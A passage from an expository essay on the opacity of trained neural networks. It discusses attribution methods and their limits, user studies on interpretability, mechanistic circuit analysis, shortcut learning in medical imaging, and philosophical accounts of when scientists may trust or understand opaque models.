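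The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range that the person is asking about, as an all-black picture usually does. And the possible models must be varied enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this. Linear models can't, and for them attributions do answer both questions. When the assumptions hold, any rule for reading the attributions satisfies

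sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The two rates measure how often, in the worst case, the rule correctly recognises models that behave one way and models that behave the other way. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, and no rule can guarantee a higher total.

A worst case may be rare in practice, since training might produce models like A far more often than models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks on each and tested whether the attributions for 20 test cases predicted what happened when they changed the features. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

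The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heat map, so the result may understate how useful heat maps are to the dermatologist. But the theorem also extends to groups of features. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the network many times on altered inputs to answer it. For the mole, that means painting over the ruler to see whether the score changes.

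Feature rankings can also change when a network is retrained. Suppose two blood tests nearly always agree. One training run may produce a network that relies on the first test, and another run an equally accurate network that relies on the second. A ranking that places one test above the other must either change between the networks or be wrong about at least one of them. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two tests unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking can be faithful to each network, stable across retraining and complete, and a computer has checked the proof. People can still rank the features of a single network, but a hospital that retrains its network every year may find that the list of important features changes while the accuracy stays the same.

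### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

LIME did help in the experiment with wolves and huskies. After seeing its explanations, 25 of the 27 students mentioned snow, up from 12, and only 3 trusted the classifier, down from 10. This was a favourable case, because the fault was easy to name and affected many pictures, and the students had all studied machine learning.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found much less benefit in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features and either showed or hid its formula. The fifth group had no model. All four versions of the model made the same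 predictions, so only the presentation differed.

For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own price estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula. People who saw the two-feature formula did not follow the model more closely than people whose eight-feature model was hidden, although on ordinary apartments participants would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

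The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula, which showed the reason for the mistake, corrected the prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

The other two experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. When participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the formula became better at correcting the model. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

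The participants were laypeople using linear regression, so the results don't carry over directly to doctors with heat maps. But the formula they saw was the entire model, which made it a perfectly faithful explanation, as no heat map is, and they still missed the mistake. If the same distraction affects doctors, a dermatologist might do better to write down a diagnosis before looking at the network's score and map.

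### Predicting what activates a unit

Other explanations concern single units. Feature visualisation produces a synthetic picture that activates a unit strongly. As in training, the computer works in small steps, but it adjusts the pixels and leaves the weights fixed. The pictures need a good deal of engineering to be recognisable, so it isn't obvious that they show what the unit normally responds to.

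In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could use feature visualizations. Participants saw reference pictures for a unit of InceptionV1 and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. One experiment had 10 participants and another had 23.

| Reference pictures | Correct choices (guessing: 50%) |
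|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% |
| Synthetic pictures | 82% |
| Photographs that strongly activate the unit | 92% |

People did better with the photographs, which were meant as a simple baseline, than with the specialised method, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than laypeople. The task was deliberately easy, since the two new photographs came from among those that activated the unit most and least. A person can pass it without knowing which images activate the unit moderately, and for a polysemantic unit those might show something quite different.

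In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the same task to more than 1,900 people, who made over 130,000 choices about 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million pictures instead of about one million. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people given photographs as references chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Units in the newest designs were, if anything, harder to predict than those in InceptionV1. When the task was made harder by using less extreme photographs, people did much worse on every network.

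Later work shows that the near-equal scores from 2023 partly reflect how the researchers measured interpretability. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes an automated version of the test, which replaces human choices with a measure of how similar pictures look. It found that networks differ mainly in how many of their units are very hard to understand, which an average over a few dozen units can easily miss. Another study found that testing single units can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* also extends the comparison to newer general-purpose vision models, and still finds that better classifiers are not automatically easier to understand.

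Someone who could predict which photographs most strongly activate every unit would still not know how the units combine to produce a label. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) judged that neither heat maps nor strongly activating pictures sufficiently explain what networks have learned, though they acknowledged that the methods might mature.

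### Can a partly false explanation give understanding?

Some critics reject post-hoc explanations on principle. They argue that a method like LIME calculates differently from the network and sometimes gives different results, so its explanations are rationalisations, like the respectable reasons a person might invent after making a decision. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both observations but denies that they rule out understanding, because scientific models differ from what they represent in the same two ways.

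Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. The law treats the molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another, which is false of every real gas. Students who learn it still understand why a sealed container may burst when it gets hot. Fleisher argues that LIME simplifies in similarly useful ways. Its sum is short enough to grasp. It greys out parts of a picture that make little difference, and it concentrates on small changes, which are often the ones people can act on. For a loan applicant, knowing whether a slightly higher income would help is usually more useful than a complete account of the network.

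This is a good reply to the objection in principle, but physicists know when the gas law fails, and LIME gives a dermatologist no comparable rule for when to distrust a heat map. For example, for one mole of carbon dioxide at 0 °C, the gas law and the more accurate van der Waals equation give pressures that differ by about 0.5% if the gas fills 22.4 litres. If it fills only one litre, the gas law's pressure is about 13% higher.

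The kind of error matters too. The gas law gets the pattern right where people use it, since heating the gas does raise the pressure. In the three-pixel example, LIME's sum gets the pattern wrong, because it implies that blacking out one white pixel would lower the score. A user could notice the poor fit by comparing the sum with the network's scores, and Fleisher thinks people should judge explanations by such checks, as they do scientific models. He concedes that different methods often disagree about which features matter, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He concludes that nothing in principle prevents post-hoc explanations from working, which is compatible with all the failures Adebayo and Bilodeau found.

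### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think researchers have relied too much on separate tools for separate questions. These tools can be useful, but their results don't add up to an account of how a network works. Kästner and Crook propose studying a trained network as biologists study an organism, by finding its working parts, establishing what each does, and testing how they work together.

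CLIP is a model that learned to match pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A heat map could show that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers who examined the network found units that respond both to a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these units can predict that other written labels will cause similar mistakes.

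The main case is a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1 that Chris Olah and colleagues described in the online journal Distill. The team first made synthetic pictures for the units in the first five convolutional layers and sorted the units into families. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors towards the pixels. To rule out that the detectors recognised particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. Finally, one of the researchers built a copy of the circuit, choosing all the weights by hand, and it responded much like the original. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a short description covers it: small edge detectors combine into lines, and lines combine into curves.

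This evidence is much stronger than a plausible picture, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably not have produced a working copy. But it covers only the early part of one network, and explaining how a network detects curves falls far short of explaining why it labels an image "husky".

Some critics object that networks have too many parameters for people to understand. Kästner and Crook reply that the same patterns recur, such as one detector in many rotations, so nobody has to study every weight. Critics also worry that people may lack the right concepts, but Kästner and Crook note that scientists regularly invent new ones. Others point out that biologists still don't understand the brain. Kästner and Crook answer that networks are easier to study, because researchers can read every weight and carry out any experiment exactly.

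The last reply is true, but it is less encouraging than it seems. The Alignment Research Center had all these advantages with its network of 432 parameters and still could not fully explain it. Kästner and Crook are only cautiously optimistic. They accept that the work is slow and expensive, and expect it to be worthwhile mainly where mistakes are dangerous. They also hope findings about one network will transfer to others and researchers can automate some of the work.

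### Explanations written by another AI model

Language models can automate the task of describing what a network's units respond to. A model receives examples of what activates a unit and writes a phrase such as "names of ships". Another model then uses the phrase to predict how strongly the unit will respond to new inputs. The more closely the predictions match the unit's real responses, the higher the phrase's score.

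In the OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023, GPT-4 wrote the descriptions of units, and the project found very few interpretable ones. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues tested responses simulated from written descriptions. These repaired most of the repairable damage from removing a unit, but only in the range where the unit is most active. Søgaard's trade-off applies to written descriptions as well as to formulas, since short descriptions are most likely to fail for weaker responses. For example, someone who knew Cammarata's Titanic unit only as "the Titanic" would not expect it to respond to steam engines.

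Using GPT-4 to describe a network's units means relying on a second opaque network, since nobody can fully follow how GPT-4 arrives at a description. This matters less if people can test the description. It is a hypothesis about a unit, and researchers can compare it with the unit's measured responses without knowing where it came from.

The difficulty is greater when a network also does the testing, because a high score then shows that another network can use the phrase to predict the unit's activity, which doesn't guarantee that a person could. Researchers could check this directly with Borowski's task by giving people the phrase instead of the reference pictures and measuring how often they choose correctly.

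People can check only a sample of the descriptions of a network's units. Suppose a model has 286,000 units and someone tests 300 randomly chosen descriptions without finding an error. The true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 2,900 wrong descriptions, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An engineer who wants a general idea of what the units do might accept that, but a doctor whose patient's score depends on one particular unit would want someone to check that unit's description.

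A language model could also explain a single classification in words, for instance by turning the clinic's heat map into the sentence "The border of the mole is irregular." The sentence is easier to read than the map, but it may repeat the map's faults and add new ones. The engineer can test the explanation by smoothing the border in the photograph and running the network again. If the score falls, the border probably mattered, unless some side effect of the editing lowered the score. If the score stays at 0.9, either the explanation is wrong or something else in the picture was enough on its own, like the second white pixel in the three-pixel example.

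## When may scientists rely on a classification they cannot follow?

If no explanation of the mole's score survives testing, the clinic still has to decide whether to act on the 0.9. Scientists are in the same position when a network sorts a million galaxies or X-rays and nobody can say how. The argument against relying on such a network has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists should accept a claim only if they have a justification for it.
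2. If a computation produced the claim, justifying it requires access to the steps that led to the result.
3. When the computation is opaque, nobody has that access.
4. So scientists should not accept the results of opaque computations.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) find this argument behind Humphreys's definition of opacity. They read his "epistemically relevant elements" as the steps of a justification, which a person may be unable to see or check. Someone with relevant knowledge has fewer steps to check. If they understand how an adding circuit works, they can accept its output without rechecking its parts, so a short program need not be opaque to them just because it runs on millions of transistors.

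The argument would require scientists to give up not only neural networks but also climate simulations and most other large computations. That is a reason to look for a weak premise, and the usual candidate is the second.

### Trusting a method because it is reliable

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. One of his illustrations is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

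Durán and Formanek apply this to computers and call the result computational reliabilism. On their view, a researcher who believes something because a reliable simulation produced it is justified. Unlike Goldman, they also require researchers to be able to give reasons for thinking the method reliable. Without this requirement, the theory would be of little use to the clinic, because trusting the network would be justified if the network is reliable, and whether it is reliable is what the clinic wants to find out. The reasons must themselves come from reliable methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

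They accept four kinds of evidence:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves the intended equations correctly. Validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several models that differ in structure and see whether they give the same result.
- A history of successes and failures with the techniques that went into the program.
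- The judgement of experts, who approve the assumptions and know what range of results to expect.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other treated the population as a network of regions linked by travel. The two simulations gave nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak. In the regional model, 5 to 10% more of the population became infected, which the researchers could explain by its assumption that people within a region mix evenly.

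Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert judgement, which can be idiosyncratic, though they do not measure how much each kind of evidence is worth. Climate scientists still have to rely on experts because they have too little data to validate their models fully.

### Does this evidence carry over to trained networks?

Durán and Formanek wrote about simulations, but they think much of their account extends to other uses of computers if suitable methods for establishing reliability exist. Several of those methods are much less effective for a trained network.

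To verify a program, scientists need something to compare it with. They can compare a climate model with its equations, but nobody has an equation for "wolf" that ResNet-50's output should match. An engineer can verify only that the network multiplies and adds correctly, and the wolf-and-husky classifier would have passed that test.

Robustness analysis works only if the methods don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in about one case in a thousand. But if all three were trained on the same photographs and rely on snow, they could be wrong together in one case in ten, and their agreement would be no better evidence than the result of one classifier.

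The track record of deep learning gives scientists little help in deciding whether to rely on a network's classification. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that nobody knows how many attempts to train a reliable network have failed, and that the failures of other networks should not count against a good one. Experts can judge a network's outputs if people can do the task. They cannot approve its assumptions as they would those of a simulation, because no expert put them into the network.

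That leaves validation, which for a classifier usually means measuring its accuracy on cases held back from training. Duede argues that this is not enough alone. The held-back cases normally come from the same source as the training cases, and networks that score equally well on them can behave very differently in use. Also, in many fields extreme events are fairly common but take endless different forms, so even a large test leaves most of them out.

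### Shortcuts that pass the usual test

Shortcut learning is when a network relies on something that predicts the label in the available data but has no dependable connection with it. Snow was a shortcut for "wolf". A well-known case in medicine arose unintentionally.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those at the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.86. The networks could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

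A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.82 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Ranking the Indiana X-rays by hospital would score 0.5, since they all come from the same one. So the network had learned a good deal about pneumonia, but the first test overstated its performance. Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported a similar failure in 2021 in networks meant to detect COVID-19. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients had come from different collections, and the networks partly learned to tell the collections apart.

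This gives computational reliabilism some support, because Zech and colleagues discovered the drop by testing the network elsewhere, without needing to understand it. But the test in Indiana doesn't cover a hospital in Texas, or the Indiana hospitals after they buy new scanners. In San Pedro's pendulum example, the theory itself shows that the simple formula fails for large swings. Nothing comparable shows where a pneumonia network will fail, unless someone finds out what it responds to. People can therefore establish that an opaque network is reliable under given conditions, but they have to discover the limits of those conditions one test at a time.

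### Instrument or expert?

Scientists routinely trust things they cannot follow. They read thermometers without thinking about the physics, and they accept theorems from colleagues without working through the proofs. Duede concludes that trust in a network cannot rest on the same grounds.

Some instruments work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the avalanche produces a measurable charge. People can rely on such an instrument without understanding the process. Seventeenth-century astronomers had no adequate theory of refraction, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. They had good reason to think that a steady physical process connected the sky to what they saw, and they could find out by trial where the telescopes worked. Duede argues that a neural network has no such process to rely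 on because, although it runs on a physical computer, a mathematical function determines its output.

That contrast is slightly overstated, since light from the mole reaches the camera by a physical process, and the function then applied to the image is as constant as the behaviour of mercury. The difference is in how well test results generalise. Mercury expands smoothly, so checking a thermometer at 10 and 30 degrees gives good reason to trust it at 20. A network's output for one photograph may be a poor guide to its output for a nearly identical one, as when the ski resort was reclassified as a "bedroom".

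Other instruments, such as simulations and statistical methods, carry out a procedure. Trust in them depends on knowing which principles the procedure applies and when those principles hold. A person could, in theory, carry out a simulation by hand and justify each step from known mathematics. With a neural network, people know which sums and products it computes but not the principles, if there are any, behind the function it has learned.

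A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because the mathematician has a good reputation and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. But this works only because someone has checked the proof itself. Duede supposes, for the sake of argument, that a network has reasons for its outputs, but even then nobody can examine them. A heat map doesn't supply them, because it only estimates how the score would change with the input, and scientists don't evaluate a colleague's argument by guessing how the colleague would have answered a different question.

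Duede concludes that trust in networks needs a new kind of justification, not that it is unjustified, and suggests that experiments on the networks themselves may provide it. Clinicians therefore do not yet know whether they may rely on a network's classifications.

Human experts may also seem less transparent than this comparison implies. Nobody can inspect a radiologist's neurons, and a radiologist may notice a tumour before being able to say how they recognised it. Søgaard asks of networks, "opaque compared to what?", and uses the diagnosis of sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, as an example. The answer depends on how people make the diagnosis. A technician can go through a recording of the night, count each time the patient's breathing stops or becomes shallow for at least ten seconds, and divide the total by the hours of sleep. For example, 105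 events in seven hours is 15 an hour, the usual threshold for a moderate case. A network that turns the whole recording into "yes" or "no" is clearly opaque compared with this count, but it may not be compared with a doctor who hears about the snoring and tiredness and judges from experience.

Søgaard notes that a doctor can justify a diagnosis by pointing to something in the scan or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had the disease. For neural networks, heat maps are a rough counterpart to the first kind of reason, and methods that trace an output back to influential training examples are a rough counterpart to the second, though he considers the tracing methods generally unreliable. A doctor's stated reason may also be an unreliable account of how they reached the diagnosis. It is still useful, because a colleague can judge whether the patch the doctor pointed to looks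 like a tumour.

Doctors and networks differ in other ways, some of which favour the network. Doctors make mistakes that other doctors recognise, and none of them would diagnose pneumonia from a metal token. But an engineer can test a network on a thousand altered versions of the same scan, which no doctor would agree to read. Hospitals that use the same network will also share its mistakes. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, so a second opinion may catch them.

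### Black holes and two kinds of black box

Simulations and networks are both opaque, which raises the question of whether networks deserve stricter treatment. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* examines a field that uses simulations and has begun to try machine learning. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world. The telescopes cover so little of the incoming signal that many different images fit the data, so algorithms fill the gaps using general assumptions, such as that the image is fairly smooth. The first picture of a black hole, in the galaxy M87, appeared in 2019 from data collected in 2017, and one published in 2025 used data from 2021. Because the analysis is so slow, faster methods based on machine learning are attractive.

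The most troublesome opacity in the field is in the simulations of hot gas around a black hole, which astronomers use to interpret the images. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the team compared its models with eleven observed properties. None of the standard models matched all eleven. Six variants did at first, but each failed at least one test when the team ran the simulations for longer. Nobody can tell whether the models leave out some physics, one of the observations is wrong, or the numerical methods are at fault. A clear group of models does fit the black hole in M87.

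This is a fair warning against assuming that a method is transparent because people wrote its equations, but it doesn't show that networks are less opaque than simulations. If a network failed the same tests, investigators would have at least as many possible causes to consider and would be able to name fewer of them.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* proposes conditions for trusting an opaque method of either sort. The first two apply everywhere. The third covers territory that people have already explored by other means, and the fourth is for new territory. They were written for astronomy, but the pneumonia network makes a useful test of them:

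| Condition | What it would mean for the pneumonia network |
|---|---|
| The training data cover a wide range of realistic possibilities | Two hospitals are too few, especially with such different rates of pneumonia |
| People look for biases that their own choices may introduce, and keep track of them | Someone has to notice that the hospital predicts the label |
| The method passes tests where the right answers are known | It did well at the first two hospitals and worse in Indiana |
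| Its results agree with those of independent methods | A new hospital has to compare the scores with its doctors' diagnoses |

A case from cosmology shows how easily a method can fail the first condition. Researchers trained a model on simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter the universe contains. From the properties of a single galaxy, it came within about 10%. But a model trained on either of two sets of simulations could not do this for galaxies from the other. If the researchers had tested each model only on the set it was trained on, they would not have found the problem.

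PRIMO falls short on the fourth. This method learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and produced a picture of the real black hole in M87 that is about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO is not a deep network, and people don't usually consider it opaque, but the extra detail is finer than the telescope can resolve. That detail therefore comes from the simulations, and no independent method can confirm it. PRIMO also uses earlier results from the same data. The paper therefore advises against drawing conclusions from the extra detail.

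So the paper does not hold machine learning to a stricter standard than simulation, and it argues that there is little need for explainable networks where its conditions are met. That seems right for astronomy, where an error is unlikely to hurt anyone and other methods are available for comparison. The paper treats medicine and criminal justice differently, because people there may have a right to know why they received a decision. A network could meet all four conditions even if no one could tell a defendant the reason for its decision.

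### Outputs that don't need to be justified

The argument against reliance depends on the assumption that someone wants to accept a network's output as a claim. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, observes that scientists often use an output as a hint about where to look instead. Philosophers have long separated the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and if the experiment works, it doesn't matter whether dreams are reliable. Duede argues that opacity does no harm when a network contributes only to discovery, and supports this with two cases.

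One concerns knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe them by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric and others algebraic, and mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but did not know exactly how. In 2021 researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature from a list of geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there probably was a connection. The researchers then used gradients to see which inputs mattered most. The top three were the longitudinal translation λ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ.

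The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the real part of λ/μ, which they named the natural slope. Their first conjecture about it was false, as they discovered by constructing knots that violated it. The corrected version is a theorem. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) - slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, and vol and inj are the volume and the injectivity radius, two more geometric quantities. Half the slope approximates the signature, and the formula limits the error. The network plays no part in the proof, so the proof would be just as valid if the network had been right only 30% of the time.

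Duede argues that the gradients only saved time, because the mathematicians could have found the same three inputs by testing which combination predicted best. This is a reply to the objection that the gradients made the network a little less opaque.

The other case is the prediction of aftershocks. Seismologists can predict fairly well how large aftershocks will be and how quickly they die away, but not where they will strike. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues divided the ground around past earthquakes into blocks with sides of 5 kilometres and trained a network to predict which blocks would have an aftershock within a year. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the best available theory. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three measures of stress that seismologists had not thought relevant, including the maximum change in shear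 stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede describes this result as a guide to a better theory, which seismologists can justify from physical principles and from the theory's own predictions.

Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo weakened this case in 2019 by showing that a model with two parameters reached the same AUC as the deep network, using only how far the fault had slipped and how far away each block was. Their result suggests that a much simpler model could capture everything the deep network did. It doesn't undermine Duede's point about justification, because any new theory still needs its own evidence.

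Duede accepts that many uses of networks fall outside this defence. When biologists take a network's prediction of a protein's shape as a finding, the output itself needs a justification. The defence covers other uses only in part. Suppose the dermatologist removes every mole with a high score and sends it to a laboratory. The laboratory's test then justifies each diagnosis of cancer, and the network is only used to choose which moles to test. But nobody tests the moles with low scores, so the judgement that they are benign rests on the network alone.

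A search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope archive has the same structure. Some 11,000 volunteers marked asteroid trails in the images, and a network trained on their answers searched the whole archive. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them by their own analysis. Those 1,701 are as secure as if a person had found them. To estimate how many asteroids there are, though, the scientists would also need to know how many trails the network had missed, which depends on its reliability.

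### Proofs too long to read

In mathematics, it is easiest to separate a result from the opaque process that produced it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) begins with the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took over a month. No person could go through the whole proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly an experimental science, because people now believed the theorem based on the observation that well-written programs usually give correct results.

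Duede and Davey side with another philosopher, Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma that morning is entitled to use it without first testing whether their memory is reliable. Appel and Haken were entitled to use their program in the same way, because it did what they would have done, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which case it was working on and what it was doing. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent.

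A neural network that had never misjudged a map would not qualify, even if it approved all 1,834 cases. Its approval would be strong evidence for the theorem, but only the kind that supports any prediction from a method with a good record. Duede and Davey don't count this as mathematical knowledge. Mathematicians do make this distinction, though the label is debatable. They have checked the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in an enormous number of cases without calling it a theorem.

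Scientists have more reason to rely on an opaque system when people can check what it produces. A language model, for instance, helped find a set of 512 points that solves part of a problem in combinatorics, where the previous record was 496. Mathematicians could verify the set regardless of where it came from. Duede and Davey mainly argue that scientists can still rely on an opaque system when its output is too long for anyone to check, provided that the system writes its proof in a formal language and a separate, transparent program confirms every step. People would know that the theorem is true because of the checker, even if they could follow neither the system nor the proof.

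Two years later this was no longer hypothetical. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled it without errors, and several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran one of the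 independent checkers over all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems depend, again without errors. Because a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in the others, their agreement provides a kind of robustness that three networks trained on the same photographs cannot.

People still had to judge whether the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, because a checker would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The statement is short and was already in Lean's standard library, where experts had examined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's files prove exactly that statement.

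Doctors can't check a network's diagnosis this way, because nobody can write "this mole is malignant" as a formal statement about pixels, and the network's score of 0.9 doesn't come with a proof. The closest thing they have to a checker is a laboratory test, which requires removing the mole.

Even in mathematics, a checker establishes only that the theorem is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with the help of several AI models. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, but does not yet prove any of them outright.

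## Can an opaque network help scientists understand the world?

If computers verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could accept that it is true without understanding why. Scientists who rely on a network can face the same problem. A dermatologist could use a network to find out which moles are malignant and still learn nothing about what makes them malignant.

Philosophers who discuss this gap distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand something else. Someone can know how every gear turns in a brass model of the solar system without knowing whether the planets move that way. They disagree about whether people can also learn why something happens from a model they don't understand. Alice, the imaginary scientist in Crook and Kästner's example, understood a behaviour fairly well through a model she only partly remembered. But she knew what each term in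 the model stood for, and people usually don't know what the parts of a deep network stand for.

### Schelling's checkerboard

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty, not opacity, is the main obstacle to scientists understanding the world through a network. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents.

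Sullivan compares networks with Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation. Coins of two kinds on a checkerboard stand for households of two races, and empty squares for vacant houses. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. With eight neighbours, a household stays if three are of its own kind and moves if only two are. Every household is therefore willing to be in the minority, but after enough moves the board becomes segregated.

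Anyone can understand this model in a few minutes. But when Schelling introduced it, nobody had evidence that such preferences determined where people actually moved. The model gave what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. It showed how segregation could arise without institutional racism, but not why any real city was segregated. Studies in the early 1990s found limited evidence that preferences were among the actual causes. On Sullivan's account, the model could help explain real segregation only once such evidence existed, although the model itself had not changed.

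Sullivan also argues that some ignorance about a model is harmless. One program might compute the factorial of 4 by working down, as 4 × (3 × (2 × 1)), and another by keeping a running product of 1, 2, 6 and 24. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials doesn't have to know which program it uses. Likewise, Schelling's model gives the same kind of result with coins on a board as it does in any programming language.

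Sullivan accepts that a model can be too opaque to explain a phenomenon. For example, someone who knew only that scattered dots go into Schelling's model and clustered dots come out could not use it to explain segregation. Sullivan thinks deep networks are less opaque than that, because engineers know how they trained a network and can use heat maps to see roughly which parts of an input matter.

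### Three equally opaque networks

To show that the link makes the difference, Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally hard to follow:

| Network | Task | Evidence connecting it to the phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier (2017) | Tell malignant moles from harmless ones in photographs | Strong, since doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer |
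| Deep Patient (2016) | Predict 78 diseases from medical records | Partial, since doctors know that some records matter but often not why a disease develops |
| Face classifier (2018) | Tell gay people from straight people in dating photographs | Very weak, if the aim is to explain where sexual orientation comes from |

Researchers trained Deep Patient on the records of more than 700,000 people. It outperformed competing models at predicting diseases, including schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. But it did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, having had the test is a weak predictor of who will develop the disease. Sullivan thinks this suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which are only a stand-in for the disease.

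Given five photographs of each person, the face classifier had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But they acknowledged that the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan concludes that the melanoma classifier can give people the most understanding and the face classifier the least, and that opacity cannot explain the difference because all three networks are equally opaque.

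The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter. Three plants that get the same dim light but different amounts of water will grow differently, and more light might still help all of them. The philosophers Räz and Beisbart raised this problem in a reply to Sullivan.

The face classifier even counts against her argument. People could tell that its link to hormones was weak because they had learned something about the model, namely that it relied on grooming. The melanoma classifier has the same weakness, because doctors' knowledge of moles supports its results only if the network responds to the mole and not to a ruler beside it.

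### How much of the model do people need to understand?

Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison with factorials. A programmer who knows that a routine computes factorials knows what it should return for every whole number, because there is a short rule:

n! = n × (n - 1) × ... × 2 × 1

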